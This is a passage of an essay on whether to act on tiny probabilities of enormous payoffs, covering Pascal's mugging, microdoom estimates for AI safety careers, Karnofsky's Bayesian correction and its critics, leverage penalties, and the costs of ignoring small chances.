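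Some probabilities should still be very small. Alexander points out that anyone can say a given lottery ticket has less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning, because there are many tickets and only one will win. If a million people hold tickets for a single prize, they can't each have a 0.01% chance, or the chances would add up to 10,000%. The trivia experiments don't apply here because their questions had only two possible answers.

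One person's chance of preventing a catastrophe is partly like a lottery ticket's chance of winning. Thousands of people might turn out to matter, so someone can put their own chance at one in a million without claiming to know much about the future of technology. The baseline risk of catastrophe is more like a trivia question, and an estimate of one in a million is much harder to defend because it does require that knowledge.

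Alexander criticised a suggestion by the journalist Dylan Matthews that a person might have only a 10⁻⁶⁷ chance of affecting AI risk. Counting the people who might make the difference cannot produce an estimate that low. If there is a 1% chance that one human being will make the difference, and that person is equally likely to be any of the 8 billion now alive, each of them has about a 1 in 800 billion chance, or roughly 10⁻¹².

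Very small estimates are also unreliable because the reasoning behind them may be wrong. If a calculation gives 1 in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that it is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the overall chance is about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possibility of a mistake. This allowance for error needs some limit, however, because a mugger who claims magic powers could argue that his claim deserves the same allowance.

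### What a "medium" probability meant

Yudkowsky usually avoided giving a number for MIRI's chance of success. He and others called it "medium", and a LessWrong user asked in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* what this estimate was based on and what would count as success.

Yudkowsky answered that the estimate was based on taking the world at face value. Nobody else appeared to be doing similar work or to care enough to start. The most obvious form of success was to build a Friendly AI, but he would also think his life well spent if others used MIRI's research after MIRI no longer existed, or if an accurate history written in the far future recorded that MIRI had mattered.

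A user called Furcas replied that this didn't turn a very low probability into a medium one. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would expect funding to produce no progress, when it would on an ordinary mathematical problem that few people had tried. He suspected that people assume important problems must be difficult. Furcas didn't dispute that funding would produce progress, but was asking about the chance of success. Furcas argued that Friendly AI researchers had only one attempt and were racing people with an easier problem, so being 80% of the way to a solution when dangerous AI arrived would save nobody.

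Furcas was then asked how likely it was that MIRI would have been valuable, supposing that everything turned out well. The answer was more than 10%, and maybe 50%. This isn't a contradiction, because the chance that an organisation saves the world is the product of two numbers:

chance of success = chance that things turn out well × chance that the organisation was the reason.

If things have a 2% chance of turning out well, and the organisation would be the reason in half of those cases, its chance of success is 1%.

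Carl Shulman, who worked at MIRI and later wrote the cost-benefit analysis with Thornley, thought both of Furcas's numbers were wrong. He listed other ways humanity might survive. Designers can test and restrain an AI that isn't vastly more intelligent than people, and can use such AIs to help solve the remaining problems. He argued that if a few dozen people could solve those problems in 50 years, a few hundred AIs running 1,200 times as fast should manage it in less than a month. Well-known people such as Bill Gates already knew about the danger and thought it too early to act, so they would probably act once AI looked close.

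Routes like these make a good outcome more likely, but they also make it less likely that any one organisation is the reason for it. If there is a 75% chance that things turn out well, and a 1-in-75 chance that the organisation is the reason when they do, its chance of success is again 1%. A pessimist and an optimist can therefore agree about what a donation achieves while disagreeing about how likely a good outcome is.

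Wei Dai, another participant, doubted that Shulman's plan was safe. He thought AIs of that kind might be much better at technical problems than at the philosophical ones he considered most important, and that people could check very little if they had to fit 50 years of work into a month. If Dai is right, Shulman's other routes add less to humanity's chances than they seem to.

Shulman believed that MIRI had reduced existential risk, but by less than ten percentage points. He called "medium probability" a big overestimate but still thought the organisation worth funding, since most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine will never invent one either.

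When Furcas pressed Yudkowsky on why he thought the odds of success were not low, Yudkowsky said that people sometimes do the impossible and that he didn't know how to estimate the probability of that. He asked what chance anyone would have given him, in advance, of writing the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction and using it to recruit International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. Outsiders can indeed underestimate an unusual person. But Yudkowsky chose this example from his successes, and a reader would also need to know about his failed attempts before raising the estimate very far.

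The person who had asked the original question asked it again when MIRI (2016) invited questions from the public. The reply was that MIRI had a decent chance compared with other attempts to reduce the risk from AI, but that humanity as a whole probably had a fairly low chance, with wide error bars. In the same session, someone asked how a person with only college-level mathematics could judge MIRI's work. Rob Bensinger of MIRI knew of no simple test and suggested collecting many pieces of indirect evidence. For example, he noted that a leading AI conference had accepted one of MIRI's papers, but that reviewers for Open Philanthropy had found another set of results unimpressive. Such evidence can show whether the research is good, but it is much weaker evidence of whether good research of that kind will avert a catastrophe.

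### Dividing the credit among researchers

Later estimates take the effect of the whole field and divide it among the people in it. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures the result in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The post's three models, which it describes as extremely naive, all assume that the risk from AI is above 20%.

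The first model supposes that 350 people work on AI safety, and that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points. Each new person adds less than the one before, because the total reduction grows with the logarithm of the number of people, n. A curve that fits the post's result is

reduction = 20% × ln(n) / ln(100,000).

By the post's estimate, adding one career to a field of 350 people raises the chance of averting a catastrophe by 49 microdooms (49 in a million), or about 1 in 20,000. If the field already had 3,500 people, one more would add only about 5 microdooms.

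The second model assumes that the 350 people have together reduced the risk by ten percentage points, an average of 286 microdooms each, and that a tenth of them are responsible for 90% of the effect. The median person then averts only 31, and even someone who does better than 90% of the field averts 269, which is below the average. The third model assumes that going from 350 people to 10,000 would reduce the risk by ten points, with everyone contributing equally, which gives 10 microdooms per person.

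The author concludes that one more person averts at least one microdoom in every model. With 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom is equivalent to saving 8,000 lives, which would cost $40 million through the best global health charities.

The agreement between the models makes this conclusion look more secure than it is, because each starts from the assumption, which a sceptic would doubt, that the field can reduce the risk by ten or twenty percentage points. If the 350 people in the second model have reduced the risk by a tenth of a percentage point instead of ten, the average falls to about 3 microdooms per person, and the median person averts about a third of one.

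Commenters on the post also objected that someone else might have produced the same research a little later, and that most research soon stops having any influence. Another commenter raised a form of Thorstad's objection, noting that a microdoom is a reduction in total risk, including the risk in later centuries. Two people who agree about how much the work reduces the risk over the next few decades could therefore still differ a hundredfold on the number of microdooms.

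In a separate discussion, a participant who accepted a figure of about 50 in a million or less thought that spending a whole career on such a chance was Pascalian, but that voting was not, because it requires so little. Somebody replied that people wouldn't normally call a lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning Pascalian if the prize was more than large enough to justify buying a ticket. The participant answered that it depends on how much of a person's time and money the ticket takes.

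### Subtracting the chance of making things worse

All these figures leave out the possibility that the work does harm. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker on the claim that early warnings about AI helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up AI progress in general. The speaker wasn't sure the claim was true, or that faster progress was bad, but thought people in the field had hardly faced up to the possibility. Talking a lot about engineered pandemics might backfire in a similar way.

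Wei Dai told MIRI that he could easily imagine its research being irrelevant or helping someone to build a dangerous AI, and that he couldn't tell whether its overall effect was good. The person who replied for MIRI saw only two kinds of route to safety: designing a safe AI from scratch, or a very large amount of international cooperation. That is a reason to think the research matters, but it could still do harm.

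Public statements about existential risk can do harm, as can the research itself. In the 2010 dispute, multifoliaterose also argued that Yudkowsky's more extreme claims were putting people off the subject. Other users said he was the reason they had become interested. If both effects are real, the interest he lost has to be subtracted from the interest he created.

A donor therefore has to subtract any chance of harm from the chance of success before using the break-even formula. Suppose a researcher has a 50-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe and a 20-in-a-million chance of causing one that would not otherwise have happened, perhaps by publishing a method that other people misuse. The total risk falls by 30 in a million. Counting only people alive now, the researcher's career saves 240,000 lives in expectation, compared with 400,000 if the harm is left out. If the chance of causing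 a catastrophe were 60 in a million, the career would raise the total risk by 10 in a million, even though the chance of averting a catastrophe would be the same.

Subtracting one estimate from the other also makes the result less certain. If each of the researcher's two estimates could be off by 50% in either direction, the chance of averting a catastrophe is between 25 and 75 in a million, and the chance of causing one is between 10 and 30. The career's net effect on the risk could then be anything from a reduction of 65 in a million to an increase of 5, so it is unclear whether the career does any good.

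The people best placed to make these estimates are also prone to bias. In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, a discussion about risks of suffering on a vast scale, one participant said that people who have spent years on AI safety, the participant included, are probably biased towards thinking that it does good. Asking a critic to estimate the harm would help, though critics have biases too.

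Requiring a minimum chance of success can lead people to choose the less useful project if the rule ignores the chance of doing harm. A bold project with a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe and a 9% chance of causing one lowers the risk by one percentage point. A cautious project with a 2% chance of averting it and no chance of causing one lowers the risk by two. Someone who requires at least a 10% chance of success would choose the bold project, even though it does half as much good.

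## Correcting estimates that rest on little evidence

Many people who distrust long odds would act on a small chance if they had good evidence for it. They object to estimates made by multiplying several guesses. They think such estimates need correcting, and that the correction removes most of the apparent benefit.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky made this argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), which criticised donors who put rough guesses into a formula and give to whichever charity scores highest. These donors often say that their guesses are as likely to be too low as too high, so the result is fair on average. Karnofsky thought that even if they are right about this, they shouldn't take the result literally.

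He compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. A beer-rating website corrects for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. Treating the restaurants the same way gives the new one 3.97 stars and the older one 4.70. Three good reviews could easily be luck, so the new restaurant's score stays close to the average until it has more reviews.

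*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that picking the best of many options makes the problem worse. Suppose a donor estimates the value of ten worthless projects, with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation, or typical size, of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average. With 100 projects, it will be about 2.5. A donor who always funds the project with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even though none of the estimates is biased.

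Karnofsky's correction uses Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The donor starts with a prior, which describes how much good actions of this kind usually do, and combines it with the new estimate. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the result is a weighted average of the two, and whichever is less spread out gets more weight. When the prior has a mean of zero,

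corrected value = estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance).

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 1 whose error also has a standard deviation of 1 becomes 1 × 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. An estimate of 10 whose error has a standard deviation of 10 becomes 10 × 1 / (1 + 100), or about 0.1.

| Estimate | Corrected value if the error is always 1 | Corrected value if the error is as large as the estimate |
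|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | about 0.1 |
| 100 | 50 | about 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | about 0.000001 |

In the last column, an estimate of X has a corrected value of X / (X² + 1), which is close to 1/X when X is large. Making the estimate ten times bigger makes its error variance a hundred times bigger, so larger estimates end up with smaller corrected values. On this model, a mugger who threatens to harm one person deserves more attention than one who threatens to harm 3^^^3 people.

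A donor who gives a claim of a million units a 99.99% chance of being worthless may feel very cautious, but would still value it at 100 units. Under Karnofsky's formula, it is worth about a millionth of a unit. He thinks people who multiply a suspicious estimate by 10% or 1% usually correct it far too little, because they haven't considered how far the claim is from anything they have experienced.

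Better evidence reduces the correction. If ten independent estimates all came to 10, each with an error of 10, averaging them would cut the error variance from 100 to 10, and the corrected value would rise from 0.1 to 0.9. So Karnofsky puts more trust in a conclusion that several unrelated arguments support. He also requires more evidence for larger requests for his money or time.

He doesn't recommend using the formula to choose charities, because nobody can say exactly what the prior should be, and he thinks experienced judgement takes in more information than a written calculation can. Ord agreed in the comments that donors should correct their estimates, but said the dispute was about how to calculate expected value, not about whether to maximise it. Dario Amodei, who did the mathematics for the post, thought the objection went further. In his view, maximising expected value may be the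 right goal, but explicit calculations are often too unreliable to be a good way to pursue it.

### How much depends on the prior

Ord also said that a normal distribution is the wrong prior for cases like Pascal's mugging. This objection is a large part of Steven Kaas's reply, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). MIRI paid for and supervised the reply, so it wasn't a neutral assessment, but readers can check its mathematics.

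Kaas accepts the basic idea and illustrates it with an imaginary product that has a 50% chance of being worth 1, a 1-in-10,000 chance of being worth 100, and is otherwise worthless. Its expected value is 0.51. A researcher then reports that it is worth 100. Half the time, the researcher reports the true value, and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. The researcher is therefore four times as likely to report 100 if it is the true value as if it isn't, but the expected value rises only to 0.54 because the high value was so improbable initially.

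The severity of the correction depends on how improbable the high value was before the evidence. In Karnofsky's normal model, a true value of 10 is about 10²² times less likely than a true value of zero, so even good evidence can hardly change the estimate. Carl Shulman pointed out that real charities vary far more than such a model allows. Vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending in rich ones, yet under a normal distribution only one charity in hundreds of billions would be more than seven standard deviations above the mean.

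The model also assumes that the error grows as fast as the estimate. If it grew only with the square root of the estimate, the corrected value would be X / (1 + X), which keeps rising towards 1 as X grows. Karnofsky's assumption is reasonable for an estimate made by multiplying guesses, since each guess may be wrong by some factor. But if errors multiply, the differences between good and bad projects probably multiply too. A log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, allows for this.

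Suppose the prior is log-normal, a typical action is worth 1, and one standard deviation is a factor of ten. If an estimate can also easily be wrong by a factor of ten, the median after correction is the square root of the estimate. The average is about 3.8 times the median because the best possibilities pull it up. An estimate of 10,000 falls to about 380, and an estimate of a million falls to about 3,800. The correction removes more than 96% of the first estimate and more than 99% of the second, but the second is still ten times as large.

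Kaas also tries a power law, which makes extreme values even more common. He sets the chance that a charity saves at least X lives per million dollars at (10 / X)^1.5. One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The one-in-a-million charities are a hundred times as effective as the one-in-1,000 charities but a thousand times as rare, so a donor needs ten times as much evidence to justify choosing a charity that supposedly belongs to the rarer group. The donor only has to narrow a million charities to 100 candidates, since a 1-in-100 chance of saving 100,000 lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives.

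Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the chance of having a given impact falls faster than the impact rises. If it falls more slowly, the biggest claims, including the mugger's, dominate every decision. If it falls faster, he expected his general conclusion to hold. Kaas's example shows that the conclusion can fail even then, because the correction can favour smaller claims without being large enough to outweigh the evidence for a particular big one.

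Salamon's estimate of 12.5 cents per life shows how large the correction has to be. If the true figure is either what she calculated or nothing at all, $5,000 bed nets are the better use of money only if her estimate has less than a 1-in-40,000 chance of being right. That is a very confident judgement to make about a calculation that contains no obvious impossibility. On the other hand, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without the work being worthless. (Kaas sets aside the possibility of harm by limiting his argument to competent organisations whose effects are mostly good.)

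Kaas also suggests imagining a magic coin that always lands heads if an enormous future is at stake and people can protect it, but is otherwise fair. Someone who would believe that such a future is at stake and can be protected after seeing 40 heads in a row must have given it a prior probability of roughly one in a trillion or more. Karnofsky replied that a low prior needn't make anyone stubborn. If someone announces a whole number picked at random from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰, a listener will probably believe them, though the chance of that number was only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

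Karnofsky also said that he had always agreed with the title of Kaas's reply. He wanted to rule out only charities that rely on the size of the payoff without making a good case that they can affect it. His prior described how much better one action is than others, and he didn't think it made a vast future improbable. Even saving one life might slightly change humanity's distant future through a long chain of effects, so the true gap between two charities could be much smaller than it looks.

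Kaas had tried to estimate one such effect. If the existence of a poor country with 100 million people brings space settlement forward by a month, each person brings it forward by about 25 milliseconds. He calculated that this speedup is worth as much as lowering the risk of extinction by one part in billions of billions. His estimate leaves out other effects that could be much larger, such as economic growth making the world safer or more dangerous. Because these effects could go in either direction, they are a weak reason to think that bed nets protect the future nearly as well as projects designed to protect it.

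### A penalty for having too much influence

To refuse the mugger on these grounds, a person needs a reason to think that the chance of an enormous impact falls fast enough as the impact grows. Yudkowsky discusses one in *Pascal's Muggle* and credits it to the economist Robin Hanson. If one person controls the fate of N others, someone who doesn't know which of these people they are should think they have roughly a 1-in-N chance of being the controller. So the prior probability of being able to affect N people should fall as 1/N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

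Multiplying 1/N by N lives always gives one life, so the mugger can make his offer more valuable only by giving evidence, not by naming a bigger number. If he shows his victim something a million times more likely to happen if he is telling the truth than if he is lying, the offer is worth about a million lives in expectation, whether he promises to save a quadrillion people or 3^^^^3. But even with no evidence, the offer would still be worth one life for five dollars, which is a thousand times better than bed nets. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the older penalty for complicated hypotheses.

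The leverage penalty supports a sensible refusal to pay the mugger, but it can also lead someone to reject well-tested physics, which is unreasonable. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the mugger promises to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) and tears open the sky to prove his powers. The victim still doesn't believe him, because nothing a human brain could observe would overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. A few days later, a colleague shows the victim some simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. The victim rejects those too, because if they were true, humanity's descendants could number a googolplex and people alive now would have too much influence.

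For the universe as it appears to be, the penalty is much milder. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within humanity's reach could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that about 10¹¹ people have lived so far. He puts the prior chance of being one of the few whose actions decide the fate of the rest at about 1 in 10⁶⁸. That is as unlikely as guessing 226 coin tosses correctly, but he thinks looking around the room gives a person enough evidence to overcome it, since almost nobody in the far future would see a room on ancient Earth. Being one of 10,000 people who make a major contribution to saving the galaxies is less likely, but only by the equivalent of another 23 correct guesses.

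This answers the worry that nobody could ever have good reason to think they are living at such an important time, but it doesn't show that the future will be vast. If humanity is about to die out, everyone who ever lives will see a room on ancient Earth, so seeing one is no evidence against imminent extinction. Kaas mentions other ways people's apparent influence could be an illusion. Interstellar travel might be impossible, some future technology might make extinction almost inevitable, or people might be living in one of many computer simulations of the past. He adds that someone who isn't sure the reasoning behind the penalty is correct can't use it to dismiss large stakes entirely, because a small chance that the penalty is wrong is enough to make those stakes matter again.

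Yudkowsky treats very strong evidence differently. If someone gives a claim a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then sees evidence that favours it by ten billion to one, Bayes's theorem raises the probability to 10⁻⁹⁰. He thinks people should instead ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether 10⁻¹⁰⁰ was a mistake, because someone with reasonable probabilities should almost never see such strong evidence for a claim they considered so unlikely. If the sky really did split open, he would hand over the five dollars and listen carefully, but he wouldn't pay a mugger who merely asked him to imagine it.

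He admits that this is logically inconsistent, since the possibility of changing his mind should already affect what he believes. He defends it by pointing out that people have limited time to think and can't work out everything their beliefs imply. That is true, but it doesn't establish how strong the evidence must be before someone abandons their prior. Yudkowsky called the proposal weak and the problem wide open, and he thought applying it to real charities was probably a bad idea.

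*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends assigning very low priors to claims of enormous influence. It concedes that some long shots may still be worth taking, either because the probability doesn't fall fast enough as the claimed influence grows or because there is real evidence for them. This is probably an advantage when assessing existential risk, because we can then use low priors to dismiss a stranger's unsupported story without also dismissing every serious attempt to prevent a catastrophe.

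### Measured and invented probabilities

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell told Lewis in a comment that even a tiny chance isn't Pascalian if it rests on solid evidence. He imagined a new asteroid-tracking programme that, according to good statistical models, has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction. He thought people should take that figure at face value and act on it, whereas Karnofsky's correction would enormously reduce a figure that somebody had more or less made up.

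Good evidence justifies taking an estimated chance of success at face value, but the programme still has to cost less than its expected benefit is worth. At $5,000 a life, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 8 billion people is worth $40. The same chance is worth $500,000 if 10¹⁴ lives are at stake, and $50 million if 10¹⁶ are.

Lewis agreed that people should be more doubtful about estimates based on little evidence, but thought they should include that doubt in the calculation as a number. Someone who finds the arguments about AI outlandish might reduce their estimate of the risk by a factor of 100, and he thought they should then treat the reduced figure like any other probability. So if a donor calculates a 1-in-1,000 chance of success but gives the argument only a 10% chance of being sound, they should value the project the same as one with a well-measured 1-in-10,000 chance.

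GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues the opposite: when two estimates are equal even after correction, the less certain one should still get less weight, and people should be more hesitant to act on it. This risks counting the same doubt twice. Kaas raises a similar problem with Karnofsky's correction, since the person who made an estimate may already have lowered it because it looked too good to be true.

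Lewis's method is better in principle, because it makes people state how much doubt they have and lets others check it. But it works only if they adjust the figure correctly, and few people can tell whether an unfamiliar argument has a 10% or a 0.1% chance of being sound. A donor who knows they are bad at this has a practical reason to prefer the well-measured project when the two look equally good. They also have a reason to pay for research into the less certain project, because a little more information may change a shaky estimate a great deal.

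### Whether a 1% chance of enormous stakes is enough

The expected stakes can remain very high even after an estimate accounts for doubt. In the earlier time of perils example, a future with only a 1% chance supplied more than nine-tenths of the expected prize. Chappell argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. He thinks people could ignore such a future only if it were almost impossible, so a critic who shows that it is unlikely has shown very little. He also thinks writers on this subject, including Thorstad, often choose the most likely model of the future and then calculate as if it were certain.

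Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, criticizes people who give implausible claims a substantial probability without offering new evidence for them. He also quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who gives a future of 10⁵² happy people a 1-in-10,000 chance, which still makes the expected number of happy people 10⁴⁸.

Thorstad's first objection is that anyone can invent a high-stakes future. One example is the "time of carols", in which everybody who ever lives will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. If that deserved a 1% chance, so would countless rival stories, but no more than 100 incompatible stories can have a 1% chance each. Most must therefore have tiny probabilities, and Thorstad would give the carols less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. He thinks a claim about the distant future should start with a negligible probability, and that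 the people who make it must give reasons to raise it.

The time of perils hypothesis is more believable than the carols, but the version that produces astronomical stakes makes four claims. The risk must be very high now, perhaps 10 to 20% this century. It must fall within a few centuries, drop to a ten-thousandth or less of its present level, and then stay there without exception for a million years or more. If each claim had a 10% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. Thorstad doesn't think even that figure is obviously low enough.

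He also objects to using the argument repeatedly. A donor might give a 1% chance each to the time of perils, a huge future population, and the moral theory that makes these things matter most. Multiplying a dozen such chances gives 1 in 10²⁴, which would reduce Greaves and MacAskill's 10²⁴ future lives to a single expected life. Few people rely on a dozen separate 1% claims, and some of the claims may be true or false together. Even so, a person who answers every objection by claiming a 1% chance of being right should keep track of how many such claims their conclusion depends on.

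Chappell replied that the 1% was only an illustration. He was explaining how expected value works to people who already find the high-stakes possibility credible, not trying to persuade anyone who thinks its probability is negligible. He regards the time of carols as far less credible than the time of perils. A commenter gave a good reason to agree: people generally want to survive and will try to reduce the risk, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols. Chappell also denied that Thorstad could treat his own priors as the default and demand that everyone else argue for theirs.

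Chappell is right about the arithmetic, and showing that something is "probably false" doesn't make it safe to ignore. But a donor still has to decide whether the probability is 1% or one in a trillion, and choosing 1% because it sounds modest can do a lot of damage. Another commenter imagined asking seven-year-olds what power of distance gravity varies with. The correct answer is −2. If 60% of the children chose −2, 20% chose −20 and 20% chose −200, averaging their answers would give about −45. Giving some weight to every model would make the answer much worse than using the most popular one.

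A commenter on Chappell's post shared Thorstad's doubt that the risk will be low enough for a vast future, but granted that the risk in the Nth century shouldn't be much above 1 in N, since lasting that long is evidence of being fairly safe. Even within that limit, the expected length of humanity's future varies widely. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for a billion years. If the risk is 1 in 2 this century, 1 in 3 in the next, 1 in 4 in the one after and so on, humanity can expect only about 16 more centuries. If each of those risks is half as large, it can expect about 7,000 more centuries.

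## Rules that ignore small chances, and what they cost

Suppose a project has a 1-in-50,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, even after a donor has corrected the estimate as well as anyone can. The donor might still refuse to fund it because the chance is so small. Treating every probability below a fixed cut-off as zero is called rounding down. Unlike Karnofsky's correction, which lowers an estimate because the evidence for it is weak, rounding down can apply even to an estimate the donor fully trusts.

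In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. He was addressing a puzzle he had devised, now called the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play. A player who ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 counts only the first thirteen prizes and values the game at $13.

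The French naturalist Buffon proposed the figure of 1 in 10,000 later in the same century. The mortality tables of his day gave a man of 56 roughly that chance of dying within 24 hours, and Buffon observed that healthy men of that age don't worry about it. But a 1-in-10,000 chance every day comes to about 3.6% over a year, and men of that age do act on the longer-term risk, for example by making wills.

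Two philosophers revived the idea of ignoring very small chances. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that practical reasoning needs only limited precision, much as a carpenter cuts a board to within some tolerance. He thinks every decision has some probability small enough to ignore, though the threshold can differ between decisions. Bradley Monton, writing in 2019, mainly wanted to avoid fanaticism. Monton argued that because a person has only one life, it is little comfort that long shots do well on average over a very long run. He lets people choose their own cut-off, within reason. Both arguments support having a cut-off, but neither shows that it should be 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in a trillion.

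The rule also needs careful wording, because its result can depend on how finely outcomes are divided. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that "ten years of happy life" can happen in countless slightly different ways. An offer of an even chance of those ten years could be described as one outcome with a probability of one half, or as a vast number of outcomes that each have a probability below the cut-off. On the second description, rounding those probabilities down to zero makes the offer worthless, which is absurd.

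Their solution is tail discounting. This method ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the worst and best 1 in 10,000 of the probability, except to break ties. It then takes the expected value of the rest. Because the result depends only on how good and how likely the outcomes are, splitting an outcome into finer descriptions doesn't change it.

### A programme refused one piece at a time

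Suppose a programme would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 1 in 100 and needs 1,000 equal contributions. Each contribution cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000. A donor who ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 will refuse to contribute. If all 1,000 donors follow this rule, the programme never happens, even though each of them would have paid for all of it if they could afford to. But if ten rich donors with the same rule each cover 100 contributions, each cuts the risk by 1 in 1,000 and all ten agree to pay, so whether the programme happens depends on how the donors divide its cost.

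One answer is to apply the cut-off to whole policies. Pruss (2022) considers someone who will repeatedly be offered a tiny chance of a gigantic benefit throughout an eternal future. Turning down every offer means almost certainly missing an infinite amount of value. If the person instead chooses one policy for all the offers, the chance that at least one pays off is no longer small. This works well for a single person who will make all the choices, such as someone deciding how to cross roads for the next 60 years, but less well for 1,000 strangers, because none of them can choose a policy for the rest.

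Kosonen proposes judging everyone's efforts together. But the $1 billion effort in her example has only a tenth of the chance of success that Buffon's cut-off requires. If each additional dollar had the same effect, the group would have to spend $10 billion before its work counted at all under that cut-off, so a donor has to decide how large a group to consider.

Tail discounting avoids the difficulty in a different way, because it depends on how likely each outcome is, not on how much difference one person makes. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 25%. Setting aside the worst 1 in 10,000 leaves 24.99% in the calculation, so a contribution that lowers the risk from 25% to 24.999% counts in full. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, uses this to argue that existential risk doesn't usually involve small probabilities. Survival and catastrophe each have a substantial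 chance, but one person can change those chances only slightly, as with voting.

Tarsney thinks people should care about how things turn out, not about how much they themselves contributed. (Some people do care about their own contribution, which is a separate reason to refuse long shots.) But he also thinks that anyone who finds it fanatical to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a huge one will find it just as fanatical to do so for a tiny increase in the chance of a huge one. He therefore asks what would happen if someone refused all such trades, whatever the starting probabilities.

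A person who ignores small chances could accept a series of trades that leads to a certain loss. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely ways the world might turn out, and a plan would save 10,001 lives in every one of them. Someone offers to change the plan so that it saves one more life in every case but 10,001 fewer in the first case. A person who ignores 1-in-10,000 chances accepts, because the extra life is certain and the loss has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening. The next trade adds another life in every case and removes 10,001 from the second case, and so on. After 10,000 trades, each case has gained 10,000 lives and lost 10,001, so the plan now saves 10,000 lives for certain, one fewer than at the start.

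This person preferred each plan to the one before it but must also prefer the first plan to the last, so their preferences are circular. Tarsney's proof assumes little more than that any outcome could be made slightly better, and that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse outcome for certain. He admits that someone who ignores only changes below 1 in 10¹⁵ might never meet a series of trades long enough to hurt them. But 100 trades are enough to hurt someone with a cut-off of 1 in 100, in a plan that starts with 101 lives.

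### Just above and just below the cut-off

Suppose we round any chance below 1 in 10,000 down to zero, and a donor can have either a 1-in-9,999 chance of saving one person or a 1-in-10,001 chance of saving everyone on Earth. Rounding down favours the first option, even though the chances are practically identical and the second would save about eight billion times as many people. The result is worse with harms, because anyone who rounds down would rather run a 1-in-10,001 risk of killing everyone than a 1-in-9,999 risk of killing one person. Beckstead and Thomas also describe this kind of case for tail discounting, and they don't regard the version about harms as tenable.

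Ignoring chances below a cut-off doesn't reliably exclude the long shots that people dislike. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, a chance slightly above the cut-off is still worth more than any given sure good when the prize is big enough. A person who sets the cut-off at 1 in 100,000 because they object to fanaticism will still give up a guaranteed utopia for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a big enough prize. Raising the cut-off to exclude that gamble also excludes ordinary precautions.

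A defender can fairly answer the complaint that 1 in 10,000 is suspiciously round by saying that the boundary is vague, like the boundary of baldness, so nobody should expect an exact number. But vagueness doesn't explain why the size of the benefit stops mattering somewhere in the blurred region. Discounting small chances gradually doesn't help either, if they never reach zero. Suppose someone counts a chance of *p* as *p*², so that 1 in 10,000 counts as 1 in 100 million. A prize 10,000 times larger makes up for that discount, and a fanatic can always imagine a larger prize.

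### Paying for a choice that was free

People who round small chances down to zero can also be exploited. In a money-pump argument, as the book *Money-Pump Arguments* defines it, someone with a certain kind of preference pays for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what choices they would face. *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) shows that rounding down conflicts with two of the consistency conditions behind expected utility theory, and that each conflict makes a money pump possible.

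One of these conditions is continuity, which infinite prizes also violate. Suppose a rule ignores any chance below 1 in 10,000. A chance of exactly 1 in 10,000 of saving a billion people still counts and is worth 100,000 lives, which is better than saving 1,000 people for certain. But if the chance of success falls even slightly, the rule treats the gamble as worthless. Continuity requires the gamble to remain better than the sure thing after some small enough reduction in its chance of success, but under this rule no reduction is small enough.

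Kosonen considers the other condition, independence, more damaging. Independence requires anyone who prefers X to Y to prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, all else being equal. Suppose a charity director treats chances below 1 in 10,000 as zero, and must choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 10 million. She prefers the long shot, because its chance is above her cut-off and it saves 10,000 lives in expectation. But suppose she will face this choice only if she wins a grant, which has a 1-in-20 chance of happening. Before she knows whether she will win, the long shot has only a 1-in-20,000 chance of saving anyone, which she treats as zero. She now prefers the plan to save the 1,000, which violates independence.

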